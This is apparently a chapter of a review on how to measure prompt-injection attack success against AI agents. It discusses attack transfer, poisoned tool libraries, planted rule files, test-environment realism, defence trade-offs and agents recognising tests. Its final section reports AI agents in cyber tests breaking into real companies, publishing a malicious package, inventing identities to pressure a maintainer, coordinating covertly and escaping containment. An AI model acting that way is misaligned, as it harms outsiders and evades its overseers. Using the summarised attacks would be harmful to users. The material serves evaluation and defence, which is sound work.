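*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that write their own tools and store them in a library for later tasks. The attacker adds a few tools to the library, with harmful code in a wrapper that encourages copying. When the agent writes a new tool, it imitates the examples it has retrieved and may copy the harmful code. Wu and colleagues measure the share of tasks in which the agent stores a new tool containing the attacker's pattern.

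OpenHands, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, all running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received identical inputs. A general version of the attack succeeded at similar rates in all three frameworks, and a version aimed at software-testing tasks reached a 60% success rate in each.

The 60% is weak evidence of near-perfect transfer. There were only 15 such tasks, and in mini-SWE-agent this model also scored 60% on them in a control condition, where the planted tools had neither the wrapper nor the harmful code. The measure apparently counts some copying unrelated to the attack. Wu and colleagues also gave every framework the same retrieved examples. This makes the comparison clean but removes a difference that could matter in practice, because frameworks may search their libraries differently.

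The comparison between models is more reliable because it covers 153 tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, the success rate of the general attack ranged from 20.3% to 41.8% across six models. For every model, the planted tools appeared among the retrieved examples in 78.4% of tasks. The models differed in how often they copied the harmful pattern once it was retrieved, from 25.9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

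The models ranked differently on new tasks. On a second benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 41.8% to 24.6%, while MiniMax-M2.7's rose from 20.3% to 30.7%. Within the first benchmark, DeepSeek's rate also varied by project, from 84% on one project's tasks to zero on another's. The planted tools helped with testing and inspecting code, so they suited some projects much better than others.

The results from Yang, Hou and colleagues are transfer rates in the strict sense, because each poisoned project had already succeeded against the agent it was built for. The success rate against those original agents is 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked, so the transfer rates can't be compared directly with it. Some of the drop from 100% when the projects are reused on another agent could be ordinary variation between runs.

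### New tasks as well as new agents

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that wastes an agent's time. (A different team ran the 2024 study of human attackers.) Planted text leads the agent to a web page whose content makes it reason at great length before it finishes the user's task correctly. The original target was a shopping agent running Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares replaying this attack on new targets with optimising an attack for each one.

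| Target | Replayed attack | Attack optimised for this target |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent, Llama 3.1 70B, new tasks | 31% | 87% |
| Email agent, Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 86% |
| Operating-system agent, Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 80% |
| Shopping agent, GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 85% |
| Shopping agent, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21% | 48% |

(The rates combine the chance that the agent opens the page with the chance that the page then has its effect. Li and colleagues multiplied the two, which assumes that they are independent.)

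Most of the loss in success rate seems to come from fitting the attack to a single task. As the first row of the table shows, the rate fell to 31% on new tasks for the same shopping agent, with the same model and tools. It was only two points lower on the email agent, which also had new tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer between agents to differences in how the agents reason and in their tool schemas, the formats in which an agent has to write its requests to each tool. These differences may contribute, but the 31% is an average over attacks built on three source tasks, so a gap of two points, or even the seven points to the operating-system agent, is too small to interpret.

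To isolate the effect of the agent, a tester should optimise the attack on many tasks at once, or at least compare all agents on tasks that were not used to optimise it. Wang and colleagues optimised their planted rule over a sample of tasks, and it transferred much better between frameworks.

Transfer also depends on how the attacker made the attack. Attacks made with UDora, an earlier method, succeeded in 84% of cases on the source agent, almost as often as OTora's, but in only 9% to 14% of cases on other agents and models.

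Repeating the search worked far better than reusing the planted text. When Li and colleagues repeated it for each task, the attack succeeded in 75% to 87% of cases on four open models and three kinds of agent. Producing the planted text for GPT-3.5-Turbo took 4,310 calls to the model and cost only $9.75. For Llama 3.1 70B, with access to the model's weights, it took 36 minutes on one GPU. Preparing the web page takes a further search, which ran for about 30 minutes with GPT-3.5-Turbo. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and a search against a current one might cost more.

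### Persuasion and routine behaviour

Some attacks have to persuade the model to accept something it should reject, such as forged review scores. Others rely on routine behaviour, such as running a project's tests or imitating an example. Attacks that rely on routine behaviour should work more consistently across agents, because most agents share the routine, while models differ in how easily they are persuaded.

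The poisoned projects fit this idea with respect to frameworks, since changing the framework made little difference. *EVOMAL* also relies on routine imitation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks even without the wrapper. Making the demands in the planted tools' descriptions more forceful didn't help. In one group of 32 tasks, success fell from 50.0% to 40.6%, only three tasks fewer.

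The planted rule in Wang and colleagues' study is an intermediate case. The model has to follow an instruction, but a rule file is meant to contain instructions, so the model needs less persuasion to follow it than to follow an instruction in an email. That may be why the attack worked on a wide range of models and why better instruction-following made them more vulnerable.

A model's judgement can still prevent harm when an attack relies on routine behaviour and never requires a suspicious decision. Opus 4.8 resisted most of the replayed projects. An agent can inspect code before running it, and some models may do this more often or more carefully than others.

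Some attacks that rely on persuasion also transfer well. Ha and colleagues reused human-written conversations on four other chat models, and in most cases they worked without changes, although those older models may have shared more weaknesses than current ones do.

These studies used different agents, tasks and judges, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from persuasion. A more direct test would use two attacks with the same goal on the same set of agents, one that asks the model for a decision and one that hides the harm in something the agent does anyway. The attack whose success rate varied less across the agents would be the one that carries over more evenly.

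### Low transfer and safety

A replayed attack can fail for reasons largely unrelated to the agent's resistance. Wang and colleagues examined 87 runs in which Claude Code loaded the planted rule.

| What Claude Code did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Used the attacker's package, so the attack succeeded | 27 |
| Tried to use it, found that it wasn't installed and went back to the genuine package | 33 |
| Recognised the attack and refused | 16 |
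| Used the genuine package without comment | 11 |

The ASR was 31%, but the agent initially followed the planted rule in 60 of the 87 runs (69%). In 33 of those runs, the attack failed only because a package was missing, and it would have succeeded if the agent had responded to the error by installing the package. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent recognised the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway.

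When attacks transfer poorly between agents, an attacker who can't query the target and has only a recording from another agent will often fail. If a firm's departments use different models, a message that works in one department may not work in another. This protection isn't reliable, though, since attacks on GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini. Even when the transfer rate is low, repeated tries raise the chance that one succeeds, and an attacker with a collection of recordings can send them all with almost no effort.

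A low transfer rate is weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who adapts. Opus 4.6 resisted 146 of 150 replays of attacks found on the other two models, but live attackers got the password out of it in half of their battles. GPT-OSS-120B resisted about two-thirds of the replayed denial-of-service attacks, but 85% of the attacks optimised for it succeeded.

Replay is still worth doing because it takes little effort, and an old recording that works on a new agent proves a weakness without a new search. If every recording fails, the developer still needs to run a fresh search against the finished agent, with a stated budget, before drawing conclusions about its safety. Publishing the search result next to the replay success rates on the source and new agents would let readers see how much protection comes from the attacker's lack of access.

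## What a production-like test environment needs

To run a fresh search against Dana's assistant, testers would build a copy with invented emails and imitation tools, because her firm is unlikely to let them send fake invoices to the assistant she works with every day. Each part they simplify or leave out can make the measured attack success rate (ASR) too high or too low.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

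| Part | Common substitute in a test | Likely error in the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that change state | Tools that return a confirmation and do nothing | Too low, because an attack can't build on the result of an earlier action |
| A full mailbox and long ordinary tasks | A few emails and a task of a few steps | Either way: long tasks give the agent more chances to read planted text, but the text is a smaller share of what it reads |
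| The framework as shipped, with default permissions | A simple loop around the backbone model | Too high if the real framework blocks actions, too low if it has features that attackers can exploit |
| The agent's accounts and access rights | Only the tools that the task needs | Too low, because there is less to steal or misuse |
| Memory from earlier sessions | An empty memory, wiped after each case | Too low for delayed attacks, too high where ordinary entries would crowd out a planted one |
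| People who approve actions | Automatic approval or automatic rejection | Too high with approval, too low with rejection |
| Filters and monitors | None | Too high |

Researchers disagree about whether AgentDojo has the first of these parts. Chen, Liu and colleagues call it static, while *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) calls it stateful. AgentDojo's tools are stateful, since its judge checks what the agent has changed, but the supplied attacks are static in that they appear in positions the designers chose in advance.

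Even when tools change state, the judge may not check their effects. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack that aims at a tool call as successful when the agent requests the call with the right details, whether or not the call goes through. A real payment service would reject some of those calls, for example because the account holds too little money. The paper's ASR therefore measures how often an attack misled the agent, which can be higher than the rate of actual harm.

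*MetaPI* is a toolkit that converts ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. In one of these benchmarks, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the agent had at most 20 tools that seemed useful for its task. Only 15 of the 51 AppWorld attacks tried to add a new action, such as sending out a password, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the short list of tools. Dana's assistant always has all its tools available, so an attacker would have more tools to exploit.

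The attacker's access has to be realistic too. *MetaPI* distinguishes bystanders, whose content the agent comes across, from participants, whose information the task needs. Dana's printing supplier is a participant. It sets the amount on its own invoice, so an inflated invoice is dishonest billing, not a prompt injection. But the supplier has no right to change what Dana pays someone else, so an instruction to do that would be an injection. A test that counted every inflated invoice as a successful attack would overstate the ASR, since the assistant has no other source for the amount.

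The same runs can give very different ASRs depending on how the test environment answers approval requests. Suppose that in 100 attacks, the assistant acts without asking 20 times, asks Dana first 50 times and refuses 30 times. The ASR is 20% if the environment rejects every request and 70% if it approves every one. If Dana would approve 5 of the 50 harmful requests, the ASR in real use would be 25%. Testers rarely know how often users approve such requests, but they can publish the 20% and 70% figures as lower and upper bounds.

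A developer who wants to know how well the model resists attacks unaided can reasonably leave out filters and monitors. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested several OpenAI models this way and note that it gives a higher ASR than real attackers would achieve. Testing to support a claim about a product has to be done with the filters on. *INFUSE* (2026), an injection benchmark for agents that use a terminal, keeps any defence under test active throughout the run. OpenAI also describes end-to-end security testing of its products in an account of its work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

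### Environments written by language models

Building realistic environments by hand is slow. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, had language models do most of the work.

1. A model reads ordinary tool-use tasks from two public datasets and infers what kind of system they belong to, what data it holds and what rules it follows.
2. The model writes this system as a program, with tools that read and change the data.
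3. One agent tries out the tools while another checks the results. The team discards environments that break their own rules too often.
4. A model fills the environment with data and writes long tasks for a user to request.
5. An attacker agent looks for free-text fields, such as comments and email bodies, that one tool can write and another can read. It keeps those that an agent reads while doing the user's task, and plants an instruction in one of them.
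6. A model breaks the user's task and the attacker's goal into conditions and writes code that checks them against the final state.

The result, ToolHazard-Bench, compares with AgentDojo as follows.

| | AgentDojo | ToolHazard-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 4 | 28 |
| User tasks | 97 | 87 |
| Average steps per task | 4.19 | 15.56 |
| Tools available per task | 18.50 | 18.75 |
| Types of data per environment | 17.35 | 18.25 |
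| Injection positions | Chosen by the designers | Found by a model |

Each ToolHazard environment is about as complex as one of AgentDojo's. ToolHazard differs mainly in having seven times as many environments and tasks that take nearly four times as many steps.

Longer tasks didn't make every attack work. Mou and colleagues presented the planted instructions in six ways. On GPT-5, the ASR ranged from 1.2% for an older combination of standard tricks to 59.1% for an attack that targets the agent's choice of tools. A tester who used only the older attack, even in all 28 environments, would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune. These ASRs include partial credit, as AgentHarm's harm score does, so they aren't comparable with ASRs that count only fully achieved goals.

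Using the attack on tool choice, the team then varied when and where the agent read the instruction. The attack succeeded more often when the agent read the instruction earlier in the task, and when the instruction was in the last text field of a tool's response rather than an earlier one. In a related experiment, instructions in free-form text succeeded far more often than the same instructions in structured formats such as JSON. A simulated tool that returns plain text could therefore overstate the risk to an agent whose real tools return structured data.

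A real attacker often can't choose when the agent reads their text. Someone who emails Dana, for example, doesn't decide whether the assistant opens that email first or tenth. ToolHazard favours the attacker by prioritising positions that the agent reads early. The team also kept only the 28 of its 51 environments that had a usable injection position the agent would reach. The published ASRs therefore apply to attackers who have already got their text in front of the agent, often at a good moment. Mou and colleagues recommend ToolHazard for stress testing and warn that it isn't "a direct estimate of production risk".

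The method can also produce training data. After Qwen3-8B was trained in 60 other generated environments, its attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 29.2% to 18.3%, and its success rate on benign tasks rose from 43.1% to 52.1%. The improvement evidently carried over to a benchmark that a different team had built by hand. But AgentDojo is also a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a deployed product.

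### Borrowed benchmarks and copied services

*MetaPI* reuses three environments that other researchers built to measure agents' ability: AppWorld, VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). Its toolkit first runs the agent without an attack and records what the agent reads. It then selects text that an outsider could control and sets a goal for the attacker. An attacker model improves the attack's wording over up to 12 rounds, and the toolkit tests the final version in the original environment. Starting from 50 tasks per benchmark, the toolkit produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks.

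Attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash without defences succeeded 44% to 50% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Attack success rates against the defences PromptArmor, MELON and DRIFT had been reported as near zero on benchmarks such as AgentDojo, but they ranged from 22.9% to 35.4% on AppWorld. Wang, Xiang and colleagues see this as evidence that tests should be realistic and adaptive, but the experiment can't separate the effect of realism from that of adaptation. The attacks adapted to their target, and the model may have differed from those in the original tests. *AutoDojo* found new ways past a filter within AgentDojo's existing environments. Running the same adaptive attacker and model in both AppWorld and AgentDojo would show how much the environment contributes to attack success.

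DTap, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, copies particular services as closely as possible. It simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, with databases, working screens and the same tool interfaces as the originals. Testers can return every service to a saved state, so they can repeat an attack from the same starting point. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks and the rest are legitimate work. Building it took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model fees.

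Chen, Liu and colleagues expect their results to transfer to the real services because the interfaces match. Matching interfaces make this more plausible, but only running the same attacks on the real services would confirm it. The attacks also have to transfer between agents, because the team optimised them against one stand-in agent before using them on others. An agent may have a low attack success rate only because it differs from that stand-in.

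A developer should also test the combination of services that her own agent uses. Agents were more vulnerable in communication services such as Gmail and WhatsApp than in finance and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious injections. An average over 14 fields of work therefore wouldn't predict the ASR of an assistant that mostly reads email.

### A personal assistant with live accounts

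Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a running OpenClaw assistant on a Mac Mini, with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They sent prompts through the messaging app Telegram, as an owner might, and confirmed the harm from outside evidence, such as an email arriving at the target address or a refund appearing in Stripe's records. They tested four models on 88 cases each and ran each case five times per model.

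The 12 harmful scenarios included leaks of private data, financial losses and deleted files. Without any planted content, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged 24.6%. When the testers corrupted the assistant's memory, identity files or skills, the average rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on which they changed.

The accounts were live, but the test assumed the attacker already had access to the assistant. Prompts led the assistant to rewrite its memory and identity files, and malicious skills counted as planted as soon as they were installed. A real attacker would first have to reach the assistant or persuade its owner to install the skill. The 64% to 74% range therefore shows what can happen once an attacker has this access, not how often attackers gain it.

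Using live accounts doesn't solve the problem of approvals either. Wang, Tu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant acts without confirmation, so asking the owner for confirmation counts as a successful defence, as if the owner always refused. Owners who approve requests without reading them would suffer more harm than the attack success rate suggests.

Testers have to copy how a product's defences are set up, as well as which ones it has. The most effective defence was a security skill that gives the assistant a checklist to go through before it acts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut the ASR for corrupted memory from 89.2% to 17.5%, but only when the assistant loaded it at the start of each session. Installing the skill without loading it had minimal effect, because the assistant didn't consult it on its own. A simpler test could easily have missed this difference.

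The checklist was much less effective against malicious skills, where the attack success rate fell only from 88.5% to 63.8%. A skill can contain code that runs directly on the computer, so the model has no chance to apply the checklist. A simulation where skills were only text would miss these attacks and make the defence look stronger than it is.

With live testing, testers don't have to guess how Gmail or Stripe will respond. However, the services can change between runs, and testers can't reset them as freely as DTap's copies. It seems sensible to run thousands of attacks in simulation and repeat a small sample on the live system. If the sample's ASR were clearly different on the live system, testers would know the simulation lacked something important.

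### New cases in an existing environment

A realistic environment can still contain a narrow set of attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. For example, an instruction can be visible or hidden, unconditional or conditional, and from a trusted or untrusted source. Several dimensions depend on the user's task or the system, so the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another.

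They applied this scheme to nine benchmarks. Each pair of dimensions allows four combinations of categories, for a total of 144, and 19 of these appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations made up only of less common categories, 15 were missing. One less common category is an attack split across several sources. Chang and colleagues give an example based on a published attack on the coding agent Devin, in which one web page gets the agent to share its files on a local server and another gets it to open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately could miss the attack.

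To test whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues had a model rewrite 40 cases from AgentDojo's office workspace. In the new versions, the planted instruction applied only if a certain condition was met, concerned the topic of the user's request and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. The table shows the results when no defences were used.

| Backbone model | ASR, 40 original cases | ASR, 40 rewritten cases | 95% interval for the rewritten cases |
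|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 17.5% | 9% to 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 45% | 31% to 60% |

(The intervals use the Wilson formula and treat the cases as independent.)

All three models had a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the rewritten cases, and GPT-4o mini's increase is much too large to be chance. The exact size of each increase is uncertain because the test used only 40 cases and a single trial. Llama's increase is eight more successful attacks. Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna partly for its perfect results on the original cases, so its ASR could only stay the same or rise on the rewritten ones.

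The rewriting could change not only the wording but also the user's task, the attacker's goal and the rule for success. Chang and colleagues therefore call the comparison for Llama and GPT-4o mini descriptive and don't attribute the increases to the three chosen properties. Some of the new goals may be easier to achieve. In one of their examples, the original instruction has the agent email out every file in the user's cloud storage, while the version that changes only content has it add a sentence with a contact address to its answer. An agent might accept the second because it does much less harm.

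*MetaPI* provides some independent evidence that attacks work better when they stay close to the user's task. On AppWorld, attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take, such as by changing the amount of a payment request, succeeded more often than those that added an action. Tests of Dana's assistant should therefore include instructions that change the details of a legitimate payment, as well as obvious diversions such as forwarding the customer list.

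### A simulation checked against a live vending machine

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a direct test of whether attacks developed in simulation work on a live system. OpenAI trained the attacker model, GPT-Red, by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. Its target was an agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers in Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products.

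GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent that, according to OpenAI, closely mirrors the deployed one. It could send attacks to the simulated agent and see the resulting tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: it got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues add that the successful attack used forged metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

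The test shows that a good simulation can produce attacks that work on a real system, so an attacker doesn't need to practise on the target itself. It gives little evidence of how often this happens. Even if the three goals were independent trials, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. The goals are closer to one trial than three, since they all involved the same agent and the same simulation.

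OpenAI's account also covers only the error that arises when a simulation is too easy, so that attacks work in it but fail on the live agent. It doesn't cover the error that arises when a simulation is too hard, and attacks fail in it that would have worked on the live agent. This second error is more dangerous for a developer who relies on a low ASR, and testing for it would mean trying some of the failed attacks on the live system. Estimating even the first error would require the number of attacks that GPT-Red tried at each stage, which OpenAI doesn't give.

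The conditions also favoured the attacker, who had an accurate simulation of a small system with a few functions. An outsider attacking Dana's assistant would have to guess its system prompt, tools and filters, and a poor guess could produce attacks that fail on the real assistant. The developer knows all of this, so her testers can build a much better simulation than most attackers could.

### Agents that recognise a test

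An agent may behave differently if it notices that its mailbox is fake. Simulations offer plenty of clues, such as placeholder names, an inbox with only a dozen emails or a company whose customers never reply. Defenders want an agent to recognise that an email is an injection, which it should also do in real use, but an agent that recognises a safety test may be careful only during the test.

The measured ASR could be too low if the agent expects to be graded and refuses more often, or too high if it believes nothing is real and carries out a harmful request because it sees no victim.

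*Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 agent runs for signs that the agent recognised it was being tested. The benchmark tests whether agents take unauthorised shortcuts to reach their goals and doesn't involve prompt injection. A broad search for words such as "simulation" and "evaluator" mostly found ordinary uses, for instance in tasks about services that really were simulated, so counting keywords would greatly overstate how often agents recognise a test. After manual review, the clear cases were concentrated in runs of one Gemini model where the permitted route was blocked. In these cases the agent usually refused or completed the task safely, but in one it still took the unauthorised shortcut.

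This pattern suggests that recognising a test is correlated with better behaviour, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the better behaviour. A cautious model may be more likely both to comment on a suspicious situation and to refuse. The search also covered only visible text, but some providers encrypt their models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 to check a random sample of transcripts for signs that the agent recognised it was being tested. GPT-5 labelled each transcript "yes", "unsure" or "no", and didn't count cases where the agent merely repeated what its system prompt had said about being in a sandbox. The paper breaks down the results by model and environment, which can help testers find environments that agents recognise as tests. But it studied unsanctioned behaviour in general, so its counts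 can't be applied directly to agents under attack.

Discarding the runs in which an agent mentions a test wouldn't fix the ASR. Suppose an agent recognises the test in 20% of runs and resists every attack in those, while its ASR in the other runs is 30%. The overall ASR is then

$$0.2\times 0\%+0.8\times 30\%=24\%$$

The true rate in deployment would be 30% only if the attacks in the two groups of runs were equally hard to resist. If the agent tends to notice the clumsiest attacks, it might have resisted those anyway, and the true rate would be closer to 24%.

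Testers can better check whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour by running the same attacks in two versions of an environment, one with realistic names, dates and background messages and one that looks obviously artificial. If the attack success rate (ASR) differs between them, appearance affects the result. Recognition may still matter if the rates are the same, because the agent could have recognised both versions as tests. Recordings of the deployed agent's ordinary work can help testers build the realistic version, since they show what its real inputs look like.

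### Benign-task success

As OpenAI notes, "a model that does less is naturally harder to attack", so testers need to measure how well the agent completes ordinary tasks in the same environment, and with the same defences, as they use to measure attack success rate. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, reports two measures of task success. Clean utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and it matters most for everyday use because most sessions involve no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. It shows whether an attacker can disrupt the work without achieving the planted goal.

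The results of *MetaPI* on AppWorld show what ASR leaves out when a developer chooses a defence.

| Defence, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ASR | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% |

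CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, stopped every attack but completed only about a third of the tasks, and none on Terminal-Bench. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks on AppWorld may have failed partly because it was difficult to get the planted text to CaMeL.

The ASRs are consistent with a set of 48 cases, so ten attacks succeeded against Sandwiching, eleven against DRIFT and twelve against Spotlighting. These differences are too small to show which defense stops more attacks. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, scored about ten points higher than DRIFT on clean utility, so it looks like the better choice of the two for this agent unless a larger test shows a real difference in ASR.

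In Chang and colleagues' rewritten AgentDojo cases, attacks on an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 7.5% of the time with either of two filters, PromptArmor and a small DeBERTa classifier. The agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier.

A defence can also block legitimate and malicious actions almost equally. Wang, Tu and colleagues told their OpenClaw assistant to be cautious about changing its own memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. Averaged over four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate changes, such as noting a refund policy, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. An owner who answered the approval requests might have let more legitimate changes through, along with some malicious ones.

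Utility under attack, the share of user tasks an agent completes while being attacked, can reveal harm that the attack success rate (ASR) misses. In *ToolHazard*, GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of user tasks without an attack but only 41.3% when the planted text imitated a conversation of several turns. The drop depends heavily on the model and the attack, although Mou and colleagues conclude that attacks consistently impair ordinary work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate never fell by more than three percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by only half a point under one of the other attacks.

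Weak agents can also look safe because they can't finish the user's task or the attacker's. Qwen3-4B had a lower ASR than DeepSeek-V3.2 for five of ToolHazard's six attacks, but it also completed less than half as many user tasks. Mou and colleagues attribute its lower ASR to weaker instruction-following. If Dana's firm replaced Qwen3-4B with a more capable model, the assistant would do more of her work and might also carry out more of an attacker's instructions.

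*INFUSE* makes these comparisons easier by running every case twice, with and without the attack, each time in a fresh container. If the agent fails the clean version, testers know it couldn't do the task to begin with. If it fails only under attack, the attack probably caused the failure, although testers need to repeat the clean version a few times to rule out ordinary variation.

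## Keeping realistic tests away from real systems

Suppose the testers give their copy of Dana's assistant a working email account. If an injection succeeds, the assistant sends a real email to whoever owns the receiving address. Live networks, real services and working credentials make a test more realistic, but they also let its effects reach people who never agreed to take part.

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that their own tests had reached outsiders in this way. All three were testing cyber capability (how well a model can break into computer systems) and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Nobody was attacking the agents, so the incidents provide no evidence about attack success rates. The way the test environments were built is still relevant, because a prompt injection test also tries to get an agent to do harm and needs an environment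 that can contain that harm when the attack works.

### Internet access by mistake

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find a piece of data hidden on another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

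In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its staff normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed this company because its domain was obscure. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the last, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

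Some agents notice that a test environment isn't real, but these agents treated real systems as part of a test. This mistake is easier to make when test environments are realistic, because testers try to build convincing targets.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after a fuller analysis, it revised that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Stating a test's limits in the prompt is therefore worthwhile, but it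 can't replace a closed network.

The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed and which went undetected for about seven months. US Rep. Casar's office had already complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months.

Such events are rare, which is part of the difficulty. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A pilot of 1,000 runs would miss an event that rare at least 90% of the time. A thousand uneventful runs are therefore weak evidence that the network connection is closed, so testers have to check it directly.

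### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

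In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a general rate of misconduct. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

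Containment would have protected the public and also made the measurements here more reliable, because testers can't reset a public website or a stranger's inbox between runs.

### A shared service as the way out

OpenAI meant its test environment to be closed. Its agents worked in isolated containers with no direct internet access and got software packages from a shared internal service. OpenAI's technical report describes how, in July 2026, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

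There had been warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the shared service to exchange messages with other agents, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
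- On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the breach. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days earlier.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to each other. Similarly, AISI's faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable, and two of Anthropic's three original incidents began when an agent had trouble reaching its intended target. Even in a test of ordinary office work, an assistant with internet access might look elsewhere for the supplier's invoice if it is missing from the test mailbox.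 Testers should therefore confirm that every task is solvable before they run it.

### What each safeguard costs

Experts disagree about how isolated tests should be. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, quoted in Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*, wants tests to run on networks with no outside connection. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a US think tank, accepts that safe tests can't reproduce real settings perfectly and argues that evaluators should disclose the limitations.

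There is less reason to use an open connection when testing attacks on an assistant like Dana's than in cyber tests. Testers can put the attacker's email or web page in a copied mailbox or website and score what the agent tries to do. The main safeguards still make the tests somewhat less realistic.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the test may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of services | Actions that reach outsiders | Errors, limits and behaviour that the builders didn't copy |
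| Payment systems in test mode | Real payments | Fraud checks, delays and refused transactions |
| Accounts that the researchers own | Exposure of other people's data | Years of ordinary messages, contacts and access rights |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Contact with outside systems | Live web pages, and attacks that need a reply from outside |
| Credentials that expire | Misuse of leaked credentials after the test | Attacks that take effect after the expiry date |
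| Stop conditions | Further harm once a run goes wrong | Whatever the agent would have done next |
| Live monitoring | Incidents that go unnoticed | Little, unless the monitor blocks actions that the real product would allow |
| Consent from third parties | Harm to people who never agreed | Natural reactions from people who know about the test |

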